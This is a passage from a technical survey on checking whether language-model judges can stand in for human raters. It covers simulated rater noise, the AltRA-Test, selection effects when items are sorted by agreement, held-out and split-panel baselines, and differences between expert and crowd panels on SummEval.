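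Item-dependent labels don't always mean that the item is ambiguous. Workers often mistook a snake for a worm in CIFAR-100 because the images were small. They also often chose "man" for pictures of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label was "flatfish". Both cases count as item-dependent errors, but only the flatfish pictures have two correct answers.

### Classifiers as raters

In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) simulated raters with classifiers. They argue that a label y should depend on the item x, its true label y* and the rater r, or p(y | x, y*, r). For example, an expert would make fewer mistakes than a beginner on the same blurred image.

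The researchers split a dataset with trusted labels into two parts. They train classifiers on one part, varying the architecture, length of training and other settings. Each classifier then labels the other part, and its answers become one simulated rater's labels. Less capable classifiers make more mistakes, so the researchers can control the error rate by choosing which classifiers to use.

Gu and colleagues compared the results with CIFAR10-H, which has around 50 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They made three simulated datasets with ten raters each and measured the average total variation distance between the simulated and human label distributions.

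| Share of wrong labels | Uniform flips | Class-dependent flips | Classifiers as raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 | 0.766 | 0.742 |

The classifiers came closest to people at every error rate, but not by much. Their distance was 13% smaller than that of uniform flips in the first row and 6% smaller in the last, where the confidence intervals for classifiers and class-dependent flips overlap. Some of the remaining distance is sampling error, because each image had only ten simulated labels. The human spreads were also partly artificial, because people gave wrong labels only 4.8% of the time and Gu and colleagues increased that share to match each simulated dataset.

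The class-dependent flips used the classifiers' own table of errors, so both methods confused the same classes equally often. But the classifiers made mistakes on particular images, and several of them could be wrong about the same image, which left some images with deep splits and others with none. Class-dependent flips have neither property, so the comparison can't show which one brought the classifiers closer to people. Shuffling the classifiers' label spreads among images of the same class could separate the two. This would keep the deep splits but assign them without regard to the image, which is how injection assigns its flips.

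### What a transplanted spread loses

A transplanted spread keeps its shape because all of an item's new labels come from one donor. But the experimenter picks the donor at random from those with the same majority label, so the probability of a single label is

p(y | x, m) = average of s_d(y) over all donors d with majority label m,

where s_d(y) is the share of donor d's raters who gave y. The item x appears on the left but not on the right. Taken one at a time, the new labels are therefore class-dependent flips, with the majority label playing the part of the true class. They differ from ordinary class-dependent flips only when we look at several labels of the same item together.

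The lost link matters because judges and people may struggle with the same items. Suppose a judge and a human rater each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong, and all their errors fall on the same hard fifth of the items, where both are guessing. They agree on all the easy items and half of the hard ones, which is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If the human labels are then shuffled among items with the same true label, the human error rate and the set of label spreads stay the same, but the human errors coincide with the judge's only by chance. Agreement falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, even though the judge's answers haven't changed.

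Choosing donors that resemble the consensus item would restore part of the link. One way to do this, using Wei and colleagues' clusters, is to take the donor from the same cluster as the item. But the closer the match, the more likely the item is to share some of the donor's ambiguity, and the experiment needs items that are clear.

Resampling fully preserves the link between labels and items, because it never moves a label to another item. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) randomly divides each item's ratings into two panels and scores the combined answer of one against the majority vote of the other. Repeating this with panels of different sizes shows how many human raters it takes to match a classifier's score. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also draws subsets of real ratings, to compare study designs that use the same number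 of ratings, such as one rating on each of n documents or two on each of n/2.

Resampling can't create disagreement that an item's raters never showed. It also runs out of labels quickly. With ten ratings per item, a scoring panel of three leaves at most seven ratings for the other panel.

### Testing a replacement test

*AltRA-Test* is a procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace a human rater. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on hundreds of resampled versions of the dataset. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than about 10%.

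The researchers tested the procedure on simulated datasets of 600 items, with four possible labels and six raters per item. Each rater gives the true label with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws a label at random from the dataset's overall label frequencies π:

p(y | y*) = (1 − η) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] + η × π(y).

A random draw can land on the true label, so the actual error rate is somewhat below η. The judge follows the same formula with its own η. For each of 25 combinations of human and judge noise, the researchers ran the test on 100 samples of 200 items. Judges less noisy than the human raters passed 98% of the time, and noisier judges passed about 1% of the time.

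They then gave each rater a personal bias. When a rater made an error, the label came from a mixture of the overall frequencies (one-third weight) and that rater's own preferences (two-thirds). The pass rates hardly changed.

Another version gave each item a distractor, a wrong label that attracted half of all errors. When the judge and the human raters shared this bias, better judges always passed. When only the humans had it, the pass rate for better judges fell to 91%, because a judge that avoids a common human mistake agrees less with people. Worse judges passed 2% of the time in both cases. The distractor makes the kind of error depend on the item, but items with the same true label are still equally hard. None of these versions includes deliberately ambiguous items, so the pass rates show how the test handles rater error, not ambiguity.

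Another simulation in *AltRA-Test* does build in lasting disagreement. It splits ten raters into two groups, with splits ranging from nine against one to five against five, and gives each group its own correct label for every item. Judges that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when they were a little noisier than the human raters. Judges that followed a much smaller group rarely passed, even when they were less noisy, so a judge that fails may still accurately reflect a minority's labels. The difference in pass rates disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

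Running the test separately within each group avoids this problem. The researchers did this on DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Four judges passed with all raters pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. This is weak evidence of bias, since the other three failed narrowly and, with so many tests, some failures are likely by chance.

### When a random judge passes

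The allowed rise in disagreement is a percentage, so the test becomes more lenient as human raters disagree more. The researchers checked how lenient it gets by testing a judge that assigns labels at random.

| Human agreement (alpha) | Share of runs in which the random judge passed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 6% to 12% |
| Below 0.05 | 62% to 92% |

They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

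The test's formulas explain the pattern. Three labels form three pairs, and after the replacement only one pair still consists of two human labels. If the random judge uses each label as often as people do, alpha falls from R to R/3, a drop of 2R/3. The test allows a drop of 0.1 × (1 − R), so with enough items such a judge would pass whenever R is below about 0.13. With a few hundred items, sampling error makes the test stricter, which probably explains why no random judge passed above 0.1. The recommended minimum of 0.2 is therefore sensible, but a cutoff of 0.1 might let random judges pass on a very large dataset.

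Injection can push a dataset below that minimum. Suppose an experimenter starts with consensus items, half "yes" and half "no", and gives a share s of them an exact 60–40 spread in favor of the original answer. Two raters then disagree 48% of the time on a treated item and never on an untreated one, while labels paired at random from the whole set disagree 50% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.48s/0.50, or 1 − 0.96s. It is still 0.81 when 20% of the items are treated, but it drops below 0.2 when the treated share passes 83%, and reaches 0.04 when every item is treated. A judge that passes the test on a fully injected dataset may be no better than a random judge.

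### Raters with habits

Other simulators help researchers decide how many items and raters to pay for. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) draw an average rating and a spread for each item, then draw individual ratings from a bell curve with that average and spread, cut off at the ends of the scale. They choose the distributions of the averages and spreads to match a real dataset, such as a large collection of toxicity ratings.

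They then simulate two models. Model A's ratings follow the same distribution as the human ones, while model B's contain a small added error. A good evaluation should show that A is better, so the researchers increase the number of items or raters until the difference is statistically significant. In these simulations, five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, a comparison based on average error needed at least 25 raters per item. For that metric, having more raters on fewer items was usually the better use of a fixed budget.

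The simulator doesn't use the items' content, and it reproduces disagreement only roughly. Homan and colleagues chose the families of distributions by visually comparing graphs. They assumed a bell curve for each item because no dataset they used had enough ratings per item to show the true shape. A cut-off bell curve can pile up ratings at the ends of the scale, but it can't produce two clusters in the middle. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a substantial second cluster in about a fifth of their sentence pairs.

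Homan and colleagues also treat every rating as independent of the ratings on other items. In practice, the same person usually rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on most of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this assumption by resampling real ratings in two ways. One method draws raters and keeps each person's ratings together. The other draws ratings separately for each item, as if every item had a new panel.

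On DICES-350, Pandita and colleagues compared a model that answered like the human raters with a copy in which they had randomly altered 30% of the responses. With 5,000 ratings, 40 on each item, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they kept each rater's responses together and 0.019 when they didn't. Each p-value comes from 1,000 simulated datasets, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two. In the toxicity ratings, the same people had labeled all 20 comments in a batch. The accuracy comparison needed 500 ratings to reach significance when the researchers ignored the batches and 2,500 when they kept them.

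Ignoring raters' habits can make an average rating look much more precise than it is. Suppose the same five people rate 200 items, and a tenth of the variance in their ratings comes from how strict each person is. If the total variance is 1, the sampling variance of the average rating is 0.1/5 + 0.9/1,000 = 0.0209. Treating all 1,000 ratings as independent gives 1/1,000 = 0.001, which makes the standard error about 4.6 times too small. Adding items barely reduces the actual sampling variance, because the first term shrinks only with more raters. The distortion is usually smaller when a study compares two judges, since a strict panel affects both scores in similar ways.

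Injection has this problem when the experimenter draws each item's labels independently from a donor's spread. The labels then behave as if different people had rated each item. Significance tests on them will tend to give p-values that are too small for a real panel, so a difference between two judges may look more reliable than it is.

The remedy is to pick a group of people who rated all the donor items and copy each person's actual labels, so that someone strict on one donor item stays strict on the next. Significance tests should then resample raters, keeping each rater's labels together. DICES-350 allows this because all 123 raters labeled every conversation. According to *AltRA-Test*, ChaosNLI doesn't identify its raters, so it can't be used this way.

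A result in *AltRA-Test* seems to conflict with that of Pandita and colleagues. *AltRA-Test* varied how many items each simulated rater labeled, from one to 200, and the pass rates stayed about the same even though every rater had a personal bias. But all the raters were equally accurate and equally strict, and the bias affected only which label a rater chose after an error. Pandita and colleagues used the habits of real people, so their result is the better guide to real panels.

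### Careless raters and divided groups

*NUTMEG*, the method for separating signal from noise in ratings, includes a simulation with 150 raters, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The simulation separately controls two sources of disagreement, the share of items on which the groups hold different views and how often raters are careless and choose between the two labels at random. Each item receives five labels.

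Keeping these settings separate is useful because both can produce the same votes. Suppose a tenth of all raters belong to a group that says "no" to an item, while everyone else says "yes". On a second item, every rater would say "yes" if they paid attention, but each is careless one time in five and then picks at random. A randomly chosen rater says "no" 10% of the time in both cases, so any given split of a five-person panel, such as 5–0 or 4–1, is as common in one case as in the other. The difference appears only when the same people rate more items of each kind. A randomly chosen rater says "no" to two items in a row 10% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

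*NUTMEG* estimates how careful each rater is and what each group thinks of each item. Older methods that assume a single correct label became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view as the groups disagreed on more items, while *NUTMEG* recovered most of it. Its estimates of how careful raters were had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE is a widely used method that assumes one correct label, and such methods can mistake a careful member of a minority for a careless rater.

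In the simulation, *NUTMEG* overestimates how often the groups disagree when they rarely do, and underestimates it when they nearly always do. It also needs many more labels to recover the views of small groups. Five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's views with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10%.

To measure how raters' carelessness and differences of view each affect a judge's score, an experimenter has to either simulate the two separately or transplant labels together with the raters' identities and groups.

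### From simulated raters to real ones

The *NUTMEG* simulation assumes, as the method it tests does, that each group has one correct answer per item and that the researchers know each rater's group. These conditions favor *NUTMEG*, so a good result shows that the method works when they hold, but not that real raters meet them.

The researchers then tried *NUTMEG* on real ratings, training classifiers on its output and checking how well they predicted each demographic group's labels. The classifiers improved for politeness, but for offensiveness they were not significantly different from classifiers trained on other versions of the labels. When the researchers read the offensiveness examples, they found a kind of disagreement that is absent from a simulation with two groups whose members all agree with each other. Raters were divided in ways that didn't match their demographic groups, such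 as over whether an encouraging remark is offensive if it contains vulgar language.

Failures in simulation are easier to interpret. If a random judge passes *AltRA-Test*, the test has a weakness whether or not the simulated raters resemble people, because a sound test should reject a random judge under any assumptions.

Simulation shows how a test behaves under stated assumptions, but checking those assumptions requires real labels. *AltRA-Test* reports one such check on CIFAR10-H, which has official labels that can be used to measure each judge's accuracy. The check covers 45 combinations of judge and prompt. Of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Human raters were 94% accurate on these images, so most were clear, and the result is good evidence that the simulated pass rates carry over to real ratings of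 clear items. The same check isn't possible for ambiguous items, because an item with two reasonable readings has no official answer to compare the judge with.

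## Real items sorted by how far people agree

Researchers can also sort real items by how far each item's own raters agreed, then compare the judge with people separately on the clear items and the contested ones. Each item keeps the labels that people gave it, so any disagreement belongs to that item rather than being transplanted. But researchers often use the same votes to sort the items and to set the human score that the judge has to match. This can make a judge look better or worse than people when it is neither.

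### Scores at each level of agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Correlation* that a single overall score can hide large differences, so they recommended sorting items by how far people agree. One of their tests used the five original labels of each MNLI item. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled each item 20 times, and they used its most frequent answer as its label.

| Votes of the five raters | Share of items | Alpha between raters | Alpha between judge and majority | Judge matches majority |
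|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over the whole set, the judge seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. Its agreement is lower than theirs on unanimous items and much higher on the most contested ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the overall match is largely an illusion created by uncertain labels. They found the same pattern on SNLI, where the judge scored 0.69 and people scored 1.00 on unanimous items, while on the most contested items the judge scored 0.37 and people scored 0.03.

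Sorting the items by agreement almost entirely determines the alpha between raters in each group, but it doesn't determine the judge's score. When four of five raters agree, 6 of the 10 pairs of raters match. When the vote is 3–2, 4 match. If people use the three labels equally often, a third of pairs match by chance, so alpha is (0.6 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.40 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The reported values are 0.39 and 0.04. The second is probably below 0.10 because some items in that group drew votes for all three labels.

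The judge's lead in alpha also depends on comparing raters with each other but the judge with the majority label. Elangovan and colleagues also report how often individual raters chose the majority label, which was 60% of the time in the most contested group, against 61% for the judge. This measure slightly favors the raters, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority, but it reduces the judge's lead from 0.33 in alpha to one percentage point.

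### A random labeler that beats people

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a judge that picked labels at random. Two artificial raters labeled each item, and the researchers varied the share of items on which the raters agreed. When the raters disagreed on many items, the random judge seemed to agree with them more than they agreed with each other.

A short calculation for two equally common labels shows why. Labels paired at random disagree half the time. If the raters agree on a share c of the items, their alpha is

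1 − (1 − c)/0.5 = 2c − 1.

The random labeler matches any reference label half the time, so its alpha is 0 for every value of c. It scores higher than the raters whenever they agree on fewer than half of the items. If they agree on a quarter, their alpha is −0.5.

Sorting exposes the random labeler on the clear items, where it scores 0 and the raters score 1. On the contested items it still beats the raters, 0 to −1. Sorting can therefore reveal a bad judge only on the clear items, and a judge's lead on the contested ones is little evidence of its skill.

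### A judge exactly as good as a rater

The same thing happens to a competent judge. Suppose three raters and a judge each answer 80% of yes-or-no items correctly, with independent errors, and the items are all unambiguous and equally hard.

| Votes of the three raters | Share of items | Two raters agree | Judge matches one rater | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 68% | 68% | 74% |
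| All three agree | 52% | 100% | 79% | 79% |
| Two agree | 48% | 33% | 56% | 68% |

The judge is again slightly ahead overall, behind on the unanimous items and well ahead on the contested ones. Two distortions produce this pattern. The first comes from pooling, because a majority of three raters is right more often than one rater and so is easier to match. On contested items, this raises the judge's score from 56% to 68%.

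The second is the selection effect, which accounts for the remaining difference between 33% and 56%. An item counts as contested only if the raters' answers differ, so the sorting guarantees low agreement among the raters but puts no such condition on the judge. The effect reverses on unanimous items. The raters score 100% because a single different vote would have moved the item to the contested group, but the judge can still make its usual errors.

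Both distortions seem to affect Elangovan and colleagues' results on SummEval's news summaries. On the summaries whose coherence people disagreed about most, the judge Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.55 with the median human rating. Its alpha with a single rater was below 0.4, still well above the 0.19 between raters.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) sorted chatbot replies by how far five raters agreed and found that a judge did better where they agreed more. On the quarter or so of replies where all five agreed, the judge matched 93% of labels when there were two options. The paper treats disagreement as a valid measure of an item's difficulty. That may be true of its data, but a lower score on items with more disagreement doesn't prove it. In the example above, all items are equally hard, yet the judge's match with the majority drops from 79% on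 unanimous items to 68% on 2–1 items, because a 2–1 majority is wrong 20% of the time and a unanimous one less than 2%.

### Raw and matched gaps

He and colleagues separated the two distortions in their study of software-engineering benchmarks. They reanalyzed three sets of human ratings, each with the judge that had done best in the original study:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, with three raters each, judged by GPT-4-turbo.
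- 400 commit messages, with six raters each, judged by GPT-4.
- 124 snippets of code rated for readability by nine students, judged by Mistral Large.

The pooled label was the median rating. For each level of agreement, they calculated two differences in alpha:

raw gap = α(rater, rater) − α(judge, median of all raters)

matched gap = α(rater, median of the other raters) − α(judge, median of all raters)

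A positive gap favors people. The first term of the matched gap is the held-out human baseline, which compares each rater's ratings with the median of everyone else's. Subtracting the matched gap from the raw gap gives the part of the raw gap that comes from pooling.

When GPT-4 and human raters judged how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, GPT-4's lead depended largely on what the human ratings were compared with. On contested messages, whose highest and lowest human ratings differed by at least two points, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the human median, while the raters had an alpha of 0.40 with each other. GPT-4's lead, calculated from unrounded values, was 0.24. But a held-out rater had an alpha of 0.57 with the median of the other raters, which reduced the lead to 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance.

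On full benchmarks, where nobody has selected items by disagreement, the matched gap favored people in all nine comparisons. It ranged from 0.03 for explaining a change to 0.30 for the fluency of Java summaries. On readability, the held-out baseline raised the human score from 0.23 to 0.40, which put people ahead of Mistral Large at 0.28, but the resulting gap was not statistically significant.

The unmatched comparison is still in use. For example, *RouterWorld* (2026), a paper on choosing which language model should answer a query, reports a kappa of 0.84 between a judge and the majority of six experts. (Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance.) The experts' agreement with each other was also 0.84, and the paper concludes that the judge has human-level reliability. But its percentages suggest that the judge is less reliable than a typical expert. Pairs of experts agreed 95% of the time,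 which would happen if each made independent errors on about 2.6% of yes-or-no items. A typical expert would then match a reliable majority about 97% of the time, compared with the judge's 92%.

A judge can also beat the held-out baseline. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge rated 168 images. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four people, while each person's correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. Averaging four people instead of three accounts for only about 0.02 of the judge's lead. But the researchers had picked equal numbers of images at each of the judge's scores. Spreading out the judge's scores probably raises its correlations more than those between people, so this result too may be partly a selection effect.

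Comparing the judge with one rater at a time also removes the effect of pooling. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* recommends this where people have valid differences of view. Its proof uses a classifier that always answers "yes" to items on which 60% of people would say "yes". The classifier scores 0.6 against individual raters, because 60% of them agree with it, but its score against the majority of a panel approaches 1 as the panel grows. He and colleagues also made one-to-one comparisons, and across full benchmarks these closely matched their held-out results. On contested items, though, one-to-one comparisons leave the selection effect in place, as the 33% and 56% in the earlier example show.

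### Two controls for the selection effect

The held-out baseline has the same weakness, because the held-out rater's vote helped determine which items count as contested. He and colleagues therefore used two controls.

The split-panel control uses different raters for sorting and scoring. The researchers divided the six raters of each commit message into two groups of three. The first group's ratings determined whether the message was contested, and the second group's provided both the human baseline and the median for the judge to match. They repeated this for all 20 possible choices of the first group. GPT-4's lead at explaining changes on contested messages fell from 0.24 to an average of 0.03.

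In the example with three equally good raters, this control would work perfectly. If three new people rated the contested items, each pair would agree 68% of the time, as often as the judge agrees with one of them.

The code summaries had only three raters, too few to split. For these, He and colleagues used the negative control described earlier, in which a held-out rater takes the judge's place. The other two raters sorted the summaries and supplied the labels and the human baseline.

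| Lead on contested summaries, adequacy of content | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, all three raters sort the items | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A human as judge, the other two raters sort the items | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo on the same items and against the same two raters | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The human judge's lead is about as large as GPT-4-turbo's lead in the first row. In the last two rows, which allow the fairest comparison, GPT-4-turbo falls below the human judge by 0.22 for Java and 0.09 for Python. These gaps are rough estimates because contested summaries are a small part of the benchmark.

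The selection effect can also exaggerate a judge's failures on clear items. When He and colleagues sorted the commit messages using only the other raters' ratings, a held-out person's alpha on the unanimous ones fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for describing a change and 0.76 for explaining it. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than people, so that weakness is real. On readability, the same correction cut Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest snippets from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

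This casts doubt on the size of the judge's shortfall on MNLI, where it matched 89% of unanimous labels. The original raters agree 100% on these items only because the items were selected for unanimity. ChaosNLI's screened raters matched about 92% of labels on easy check items, which had passed a stricter test of consensus. The items differ, but the comparison suggests that a new human rater would also miss a fair number of MNLI's unanimous labels.

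### Judges from 2026

He and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They also tested CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems that combine several AI agents, both running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

| Alpha with the median rating | Held-out human | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a change, all messages | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
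| Explaining a change, all messages | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Explaining a change, contested messages | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Readability, all snippets | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

On contested messages, all three models scored above the raters' agreement with each other (0.40), but none scored above the held-out baseline. On contested Python summaries, all three seemed far better than people at judging content adequacy, with alphas of 0.27 to 0.40 compared with −0.02, but a human judge gets a similar advantage on these summaries.

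The newer models weren't consistently better than the older ones. They did better than GPT-4 at judging how well messages describe a change, where GPT-4 scored 0.41, but worse on explanations, where it scored 0.75. The comparison may favor GPT-4, because the original study had picked GPT-4 and its prompt as the best of several combinations, and He and colleagues reused that prompt for the new models without adapting it.

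CodeVisionary is the strongest candidate for a judge that outperforms individual raters. Its alpha for readability was 0.52 across all snippets, compared with 0.40 for a held-out student. In a stricter check, which excluded the held-out student from both the sorting and the median, its lead of 0.16 was statistically significant. Sorting can't explain this lead, because the comparison covers every snippet. One possible reason is that CodeVisionary's agents negotiate a joint score, so the comparison is between a kind of panel and a single person. The students also agreed poorly with each other, at 0.23, so being closer to their median doesn't show that CodeVisionary is a better judge of readability.

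Alpha can also mislead when items are sorted into groups, because one label often dominates a group. On messages whose explanations all six people had rated the same, Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03, which He and colleagues attribute to skewed ratings. In an extreme case from Elangovan and colleagues, a judge of chatbot replies matched the human majority on 97% of items but had an alpha of −0.01. Reporting percentage agreement alongside alpha makes such cases easy to spot.

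### Consensus among a few raters

Small panels make sorting unreliable too. If five raters are each right 80% of the time, they will all agree on 33% of equally hard yes-or-no items and split 3–2 on 26%. A researcher would put these two sets of items in different groups even though they differ only by luck.

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, found that new raters may disagree about real items that earlier raters labeled unanimously. They chose 12 MNLI items with five identical labels, planning to use them to catch inattentive raters. At least ten new people rated each item and explained their answers. The most common label stayed the same on all 12, but many raters gave other answers and explained them reasonably.

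In one item, the text describes wax models of river gods on display in a museum, and raters judge whether thousands of people come to see them. All five original raters chose "neutral", because the text doesn't mention visitors. In the new ratings, "neutral" received 73% of the weight and "true" 23%. One person reasoned that museums generally attract many people. The new instructions may have encouraged such answers, since they asked whether the statement was "most likely to be true" and let people choose several labels. But the case still shows that five matching votes don't rule out a second reasonable reading.

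With enough raters, unanimity may disappear. Elangovan and colleagues found no unanimous conversations in DICES-350, which has a panel of more than 100 raters. Raters reached 80% agreement on only 23% of the conversations. On these, the judge, Llama 3 70B, matched the majority 34% of the time, compared with 43% on the most contested conversations. This reverses the usual pattern and shows that a judge's errors aren't always more common on items that divide people.

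### Consequences for injection

An experimenter who chooses consensus and donor items by their votes brings the selection effect into the injection test. In the example with five raters, every item has a true spread of 80–20. The experimenter would use the unanimous items as consensus items and the 3–2 items as donors, then transplant a 60–40 spread, which exaggerates the donors' real disagreement.

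An experimenter can avoid this effect by choosing donors with one set of labels and transplanting the spreads of another, without filtering them again. The SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI allow this, because Nie and colleagues chose items by their five old labels and then collected 100 new ones for each. Picking only the most divided of the new spreads would bring back only a little of the effect, since the sampling error of a 60% share among 100 raters is about five percentage points.

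Injection also lowers the human baseline automatically. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of a set of consensus items, where the correct answer is "yes" for half and "no" for the other half. The experimenter gives every item many labels, split 60–40 in favor of the original answer.

| Alpha | Before injection | After injection |
|---|---|---|
| Between two raters | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Held-out rater with majority of the others | 1.00 | 0.20 |
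| Judge with majority | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The judge starts 0.20 behind people and ends 0.76 ahead of them on the raw comparison, or 0.60 ahead on the matched one. Matching the baseline removes only a small part of the apparent lead because the injected labels don't come from people who read these items.

Putting a human in the judge's place can correct this, but only if that person's original labels stay intact. If the experimenter holds out one of the injected "raters", that rater will match the majority 60% of the time, the same as the baseline, and the judge's lead will look genuine. A real rater who labeled the items before the injection would match the majority almost every time and beat the baseline by nearly 0.80, more than the judge does, so the experimenter could tell that the injection created the lead. The experimenter should set that rater aside from the start and choose the consensus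 items using only the others. Otherwise, the rater will agree perfectly with the majority because of how the items were chosen.

| Control | Raters needed | Use with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human baseline | 4 | Calculate it from the original labels |
| Human in the judge's place | 3 | Reserve one rater's original labels |
| Split panel | 6 | Let three raters choose the consensus items and three others set the baseline before injection |

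The held-out baseline needs four raters because holding out one of three leaves only two, and the median of two ratings is just their average, which does little to reduce error. He and colleagues found that with three raters, the baseline was mostly about the same as the raters' agreement with each other. Drawing more injected labels doesn't help, since they don't show how real people would rate the consensus item.

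Injection has one advantage over sorting, which is that randomly treated items differ from untreated ones only by chance before their labels change. Groups sorted by agreement can also differ in topic, length or difficulty. But random treatment doesn't provide a human baseline for the treated items.

Human-Ceiling Agreement, a summary score that He and colleagues propose, reacts to injection in an unexpected way. It measures how close a judge is to individual raters, on a scale where 0 matches random scoring and 1 matches people. For each item, let H be the average distance between two raters, J the distance between judge and rater, and R the distance between a random scorer and a rater. The weight w is R − H, or zero if that is negative, and the score is

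Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H).

The weights give clear items the most influence. In the example, an untreated item has a weight of 0.50 and a treated one 0.02. If a fifth of the items are treated, the judge's score stays at 0.80, so the injection is almost invisible. If all are treated, the score jumps to 4, because the human reference has moved close to random scoring. He and colleagues warn that scores above 1 do not necessarily mean more accurate judgments, and advise reporting how far apart the human and random references are.

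Many existing datasets have too few ratings for these checks. According to Pandita and colleagues, evaluations typically collect three to five ratings per item and lack identifiers linking a person's ratings across items. Three ratings are enough to put a human in the judge's place, which He and colleagues did for the code summaries without knowing who had given each rating. A split panel needs at least six raters, one more than the larger of these datasets provide.

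## Who rated the items and how they were asked

A label spread depends on who rated the item and what they were asked, as well as on the item itself. The controls in the previous section allow a fair comparison between a judge and one panel, but they can't show whether other people, or the same people given a different form, would have split the same way. If not, the spread is a poor measure of the item's ambiguity, and a worse one once an experimenter moves it to another item.

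### One judge, two panels

SummEval is unusual in having two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowd workers, rate the same news summaries. Each panel scored 1,600 summaries (16 systems each summarized 100 articles) from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5-32B score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average.

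| Correlation | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge with crowd workers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts with crowd workers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowd worker with the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

This judge would seem fairly good to a developer who had only the expert ratings and useless to one who had only the crowd ratings. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's weakness can't explain the gap. A stronger judge doesn't match the crowd any better either. Narayanan tested six sizes of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

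SummEval had already reported that the two panels' ratings were uncorrelated, and it relied on the experts. According to Narayanan, the SummEval results of Elangovan and colleagues, described in the previous section, also use only the expert ratings. Their finding that the judge did better than single raters on contested summaries therefore applies only to summaries on which three experts disagreed.

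### Why correcting for noise doesn't help

When a judge agrees poorly with people, researchers often suspect that the human ratings are noisy. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = r / √R,

where r is the observed correlation and R is the panel's reliability, meaning the correlation to expect between its average ratings and those of a similar panel. For coherence, R is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers. The correction raises the judge's correlation from 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts, and from 0.030 to 0.033 with the crowd.

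The correction has so little effect because both panels are reliable, and reliable raters can still agree about the wrong thing.

Narayanan used a different check, which measures how much of the variation in the scores comes from the system that wrote the summary and how much from the article.

| Variation explained by | Judge | Experts | Crowd workers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
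| System | 32–45% | 18–34% | about 1% | 1% |
| Article | 13–18% | 5–23% | 11–16% | 6% |

The crowd's ratings contain no detectable information about which system wrote a summary, although the benchmark is meant to compare systems. The ratings do vary with the article, so they aren't random.

It is unknown why the panels differ. Both had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's scores in the second, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. Narayanan therefore warns against concluding that crowd workers are worse raters. System and article together also explain less than a fifth of the variation in the crowd's average ratings, although most of that variation is shared among the workers. Narayanan's checks don't rule out a data error that attached crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article. Such an error would preserve the workers'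 agreement with each other and the differences between articles, so the reliability figures would still look healthy, but it would erase any link between the crowd's ratings and the systems or the experts' ratings.

### Crowd and expert preferences

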